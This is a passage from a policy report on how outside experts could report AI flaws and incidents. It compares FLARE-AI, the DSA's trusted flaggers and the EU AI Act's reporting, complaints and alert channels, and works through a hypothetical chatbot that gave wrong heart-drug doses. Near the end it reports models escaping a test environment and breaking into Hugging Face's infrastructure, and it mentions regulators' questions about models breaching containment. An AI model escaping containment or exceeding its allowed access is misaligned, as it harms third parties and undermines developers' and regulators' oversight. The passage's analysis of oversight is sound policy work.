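In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source reporting system they built along these lines. They first compared 12 existing systems, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, had seven fields, and the longest, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Recipients said it was critical to know whether a reporter had already published the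 flaw or was about to, but only two of the forms included this question.

Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on them. FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
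- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, since possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it or send it in one submission to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally or format them for regulators such as the AI Office.

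The survey is good evidence that reporting is fragmented, though there is less evidence that FLARE-AI fixes the problem. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, and the team corrected the difficulties the researchers ran into, such as ambiguous terms. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or helps developers deal with them faster.

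A form that sends a report to 30 recipients with one click could also make sorting harder, because it spreads mistaken reports as widely as good ones. Longpre and colleagues warn that people could abuse such a form without proper access controls. Well-structured reports take less time to read, but a developer still has to decide which to open first. Open reporting and priority status are compatible, since the developer could accept everyone's reports in a common format and move those from people with a good record up the queue.

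### How the two approaches differ

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven dimensions on which such systems vary. The DSA's trusted flagging and FLARE-AI differ on nearly all of them:

| Dimension | Trusted flagging under the DSA | FLARE-AI |
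|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly accountability | Mainly learning from flaws |
| Who reports, and to whom | Accredited organisations, to a platform | Anyone, to recipients they choose |
| Type of incident | Illegal content | Safety, security and rights problems |
| How far the risk has developed | Content already online | Anything from a hazard to actual harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Reporting is voluntary, but the platform must respond | Voluntary on both sides |
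| Anonymity | Public list of flaggers | Anonymous reports allowed |
| What follows a report | The platform decides, and the flagger publishes yearly figures | Each recipient decides what to do |

The policy goal matters most because it affects many of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since people share less about their mistakes when they expect a penalty. A developer might welcome an expert's private report of a flaw but resent an annual table from the same expert showing how often it ignored such reports. The designers of an AI version of trusted flagging would have to choose between learning and accountability, or build a separate system for each.

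Wei and Heim also give a reason not to rely on a small group of reporters. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. Trusted flagging would lose such information only if developers neglected reports outside the priority queue, which is a real risk when reviewers are short of time.

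None of the seven dimensions covers the order in which recipients read reports, which is the main thing trusted flagger status changes. Wei and Heim come closest when they discuss flaws that only experts or red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) are likely to find. They say these flaws may need a separate channel from ordinary users' reports, and that operators must keep product complaints from overwhelming the system. A separate channel for experts could work much like priority status if the developer staffed it well, but they don't propose accreditation or a legal duty to answer experts first.

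### An exchange for members

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in which organisations would gain standing by becoming members. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, describes the proposal in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted the plan, mainly to deal with AI security incidents. Participating organisations would share what they learn from failures. Governments and standards bodies could join only as "non-controlling observers".

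SAFE has little in common with Article 22 except that both give some organisations a status others lack. No regulator accredits SAFE's members, and it exists mainly to let companies that build or use AI tell one another about failures, including their own. An independent researcher reporting a flaw would gain little from it unless a member took up the case.

Accascina compares SAFE with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which he once reported accidentally flying into controlled airspace without clearance. Pilots send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and those who report promptly get limited immunity for inadvertent violations. The reports stay confidential, but the lessons are open to every pilot. Accascina wants SAFE to follow the same rule and to give public-interest institutions a say in how it classifies incidents, because otherwise developers outside the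 exchange will repeat mistakes that its members already understand.

Companies would also need a reason to take part. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied to Accascina that pilots report because they get immunity, and that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same. The aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. But when the US railway regulator set up a similar programme, only 23 of 800 companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

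## Would the trusted flagger model work for AI incidents?

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to report their own failures, and it gives outsiders several ways to raise concerns. But none of these requires companies to give priority to reports from outside experts, as Article 22 of the DSA requires platforms to do for trusted flaggers.

### What developers must report

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The EU's main duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These developers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible fixes, to the AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI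 Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Read literally, the definition excludes a flaw that has not yet caused any of these harms, however dangerous it is.

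Article 73 of the AI Act places a similar duty on developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These developers report to national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as giving those authorities an early warning system.

Article 73 probably has no practical effect before December 2027, because no system legally counts as high-risk until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 73, and a law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that the provisions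 the Omnibus left alone have applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus does not state that Article 73 has no practical effect until the definition applies; this is an inference from how the provisions fit together.

### Forty wrong doses

A hypothetical case shows what an outsider can do about an AI incident today. A patient-safety group collects 40 conversations in which the same chatbot gave a wrong dose for a common heart drug. Three of the patients ended up in hospital. The company that runs the chatbot also built the underlying model, which is classed as having systemic risk.

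The group first emails the developer. The DSA gives no priority to reports about private conversations, but the email may still have a legal effect. Three patients are in hospital, which looks like serious harm to health, so the developer probably has to tell the AI Office once it knows about them. The other 37 conversations show a flaw that hurt nobody, so the developer does not have to report them. A developer that never opens the email may be failing in its duty to track incidents, but the AI Office would struggle to find out.

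Next the group tries the AI Office's complaints tool, based on Article 85. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may use it, though not anonymously. The complaint must concern a system that the AI Office supervises directly. This includes most chatbots that run on their own developer's model, so the group meets this requirement. The group must also allege a breach of the Act, and a wrong dose is not obviously one. The most relevant duties, to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, are in Article 55, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, so the group can't use it for the one complaint that fits its evidence.

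Under Article 89(2) of the AI Act, only downstream providers, companies that build products on someone else's model, can use the complaints channel for Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* asks complainants to explain why they qualify. The patient-safety group wouldn't qualify because it doesn't build products on the model. A firm that runs a pharmacy app on the same model could complain, if it was willing to risk a dispute with its supplier.

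The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional link to the developer, including employees, contractors and shareholders. They can report anonymously. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2025) reports that the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected these people against retaliation. The group can't use this tool either, but an employee who saw colleagues ignore the group's email could, and would get definite deadlines, which trusted flaggers do not get under the DSA.

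The group could also go through a national authority. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office may act on an outsider's complaint, but when a market surveillance authority sends it a reasoned request about a suspected breach, it must take "utmost account" of the request and respond within four months. Only public bodies get this kind of priority status, so the group's best move may be to convince its national authority that the developer has broken the Act.

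### The qualified alert

The qualified alert is the closest thing to priority status for independent experts. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the scientific panel may send one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions to be classified as a model with systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for concern, and give a contact point at the developer.

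*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for the panel's alerts. The panel has up to 60 experts, who serve two-year terms in a personal capacity. Any member may start preparing an alert, but sending it takes a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to close the alert or act on it, for example by demanding information or evaluating the model. If the Office first asks for more information about the alert, the two weeks start when it receives that information.

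An alert does not guarantee an investigation. Recital 163, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 only provides that the European Commission "may" use its powers. Similarly, a trusted flagger's notice secures a decision but not a particular outcome.

To get an alert issued, the patient-safety group would need support from panel members. If three of them ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing at which outsiders give evidence. The group would then need 31 experts to agree that wrong doses are a risk at Union level. They might agree if the same model is misleading patients in many countries. But medication errors fit poorly with the panel's first areas of work, which include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control over models.

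No qualified alert has become public. The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026. Neither the Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, nor its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions an alert. The panel may still have issued one, because the implementing regulation's publication requirement covers the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts.

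The panel has already influenced enforcement, although no alert has been announced. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. Informal access to the regulator may be more useful to the panel than its formal power to send alerts.

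### What would carry over from Article 22

There seems to be no published part-by-part comparison of Article 22 with AI incident reporting, so the analysis below is original except where a source is cited. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

When a trusted flagger reports an item at a specific address, the platform's reviewer sees what the flagger saw. A chatbot's answer to the same question can vary between runs, so a developer checking a report may not see the error. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a heart drug in one run out of 50. If the developer asks the question 20 times, the chance that it sees no wrong answer is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so even an honest developer would probably fail to reproduce the flaw. It would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, and by then it may have replaced the model with a new version.

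The group's 40 conversations do not establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many patients asked the question and got the right answer. Measuring that rate could take several hundred runs, which is far more work than copying a link. A useful AI notice would have to describe a behaviour rather than an item, much like the flaw report that Longpre and Appel proposed.

The illegality standard is a bigger obstacle, because a wrong dose is usually not illegal. The developer's usage policy could replace it, but then the developer would write the rules for judging its product and could relax them when reports became inconvenient. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident would cover the three patients in hospital but not the 37 warnings that more patients might follow, and preventing harm is much of the reason to listen to experts early.

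The law does provide a clear standard in one area. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. Under the preamble to the European Union's Omnibus, possible safeguards include notice and action mechanisms, and developers are expected to correct misuse reported to them. Regulators have already accredited child-protection hotlines under the DSA to recognise this material. Letting these hotlines send priority notices to AI developers would be a small step, although national law would still determine whether a hotline may test a model for such output.

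The remedies also differ from those for illegal content. A developer might filter dosage answers, refer patients to the package leaflet or retrain the model, the expensive option that worried Zhang. Each of these can cause harm. For example, a filter that blocks every question about doses also fails a nurse who needs a quick check. The law should therefore set a deadline for the developer to decide on a report and give reasons, not to complete the fix.

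Accredited groups could report an incident to the developer, which can fix the flaw but has reasons to play it down, or to the AI Office, which can put pressure on the developer but has few staff. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. It would make sense for the groups to report to the developer and send a copy to the AI Office, which would open it only if the developer missed a deadline or the group disputed the developer's answer. The copy would also stop the developer from claiming that it had never received the report.

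Independence from the recipient of a report is harder to secure for AI incidents than under the DSA. Someone testing a model may need a research account, a higher usage limit or a version with its safeguards switched off, all of which the developer grants and can withdraw. The scientific panel's rules bar members from working for a developer or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. If the same wording applied to testers, it might exclude groups that accepted free access, and many groups could not afford to pay. The AI Office is already considering the question and has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Requiring groups to disclose their access, and developers to give reasons when they withdraw it, would probably work better than a ban.

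Finally, a regulator has to know which accredited groups are accurate. Scoring groups by how often the developer agrees with them would put those that report rare flaws at a disadvantage, since in the example above the developer would wrongly reject two correct reports out of three. It would also favor groups that send only obvious and trivial flaws. It would be fairer for an independent laboratory to rerun a random sample of reports and check whether the error rate it finds is consistent with the rate the group stated, with severity scored separately.

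### How much would priority gain?

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports in a month, of which 100 are serious, and has time to read 1,000. If it picks those 1,000 at random, it will find about 10 of the serious ones.

Now suppose that accredited groups sent 100 of the 10,000 reports, and that 50 of those are serious. The developer reads those 100 first and finds all 50. The other 50 serious reports are among the remaining 9,900. The developer has time to read 900 of these and finds four or five more serious reports, for a total of about 55.

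In general, if accredited groups send *n* reports and a share *p* of them are serious, the developer can expect to find *np* + (1,000 − *n*)(100 − *np*)/(10,000 − *n*) serious reports, as long as *n* is no more than 1,000. The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Accredited reports | Serious ones among them | Serious reports found in all |
|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | – | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | about 55 |
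| 100 | 10 | about 18 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | about 9 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

If only 1% of the accredited reports are serious, the same share as among all reports, giving them priority has no benefit. It also does almost no harm, because the 100 accredited reports take up only a tenth of the developer's reading time. With numbers like these, a regulator could accredit groups on trial and drop those whose reports turn out to be no better than the public's.

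The last row is more worrying because the accredited groups send 1,000 reports, find the same 50 serious problems, and use up all the reading time. Nobody reads the public's reports, including another 50 serious ones. An AI scheme would therefore need to limit how many reports accredited groups can send, as well as require accuracy. The DSA has no fixed limit, but its flaggers send such a small share of the notices that the largest platforms receive that they hardly need one.

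Random order is also a weak baseline, since developers can use software to sort reports by content. If sorting alone put 60 of the 100 serious reports among the first 1,000, and worked equally well on everyone's reports, adding priority for the accurate groups would raise the total to just under 80, a gain of about 20 serious reports instead of about 45. Expert reports may also take longer to check, but if each took five times as long as an ordinary one, the developer in the original example would still find about 53 serious reports.

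### Who would do it, and what would they miss?

The weakest part of the idea is its reliance on unpaid labour. DSA flaggers already struggle to do unpaid work, and several hundred test runs reviewed by a pharmacist cost more than finding a counterfeit toy. The scientific panel has a milder version of the same problem, because its members are paid for tasks the AI Office requests but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The Omnibus lets the AI Office appoint independent outside experts for the AI systems it supervises, and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The Office could use its power to appoint experts to commission tests from accredited groups, and pay for them regardless of the results so that no group earned more by reporting more problems. This would pay for planned testing, but not for the work of the group that finds 40 wrong doses by chance.

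Developers that control access, rival companies and governments could all capture trusted flaggers. A rival might fund a group to flood a competitor with reports, and a government might use a friendly organisation to get lawful but unwelcome answers blocked. The DSA requires independence only from platforms, which would be too narrow for AI. Whoever approves AI flaggers should also ask about money from competing developers and instructions from governments. Giving priority only to safety flaws that others can reproduce would also help, because complaints about a chatbot's political opinions would then get no special treatment.

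If accredited groups send few reports, giving them priority only slightly reduces the chance that a developer reads a report from the public. In the main example, that chance falls from 10% to about 9%. The greater risk is that developers start to take unaccredited reports less seriously. The first patient to notice a wrong dose, for example, will almost certainly not belong to an accredited group. Developers could guard against this by reserving part of their reading time for a random sample of public reports, which would also show whether the accredited groups were missing anything.

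No such adjustment helps with incidents inside a developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An accredited group could at most have seen the damage at Hugging Face, and could not have known about an escape that reached nobody outside OpenAI. OpenAI did tell the AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. (Herbosch sits on the scientific panel.) According to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk, it is unclear whether the Act covers the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape during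 testing.

Even where the duty to report is clear, regulators depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. An open letter from The Future Society and other organisations makes this point about the AI Act's most demanding obligations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The whistleblower tool is more useful for these incidents than any version of Article 22, because the people who know about them work for the developer.
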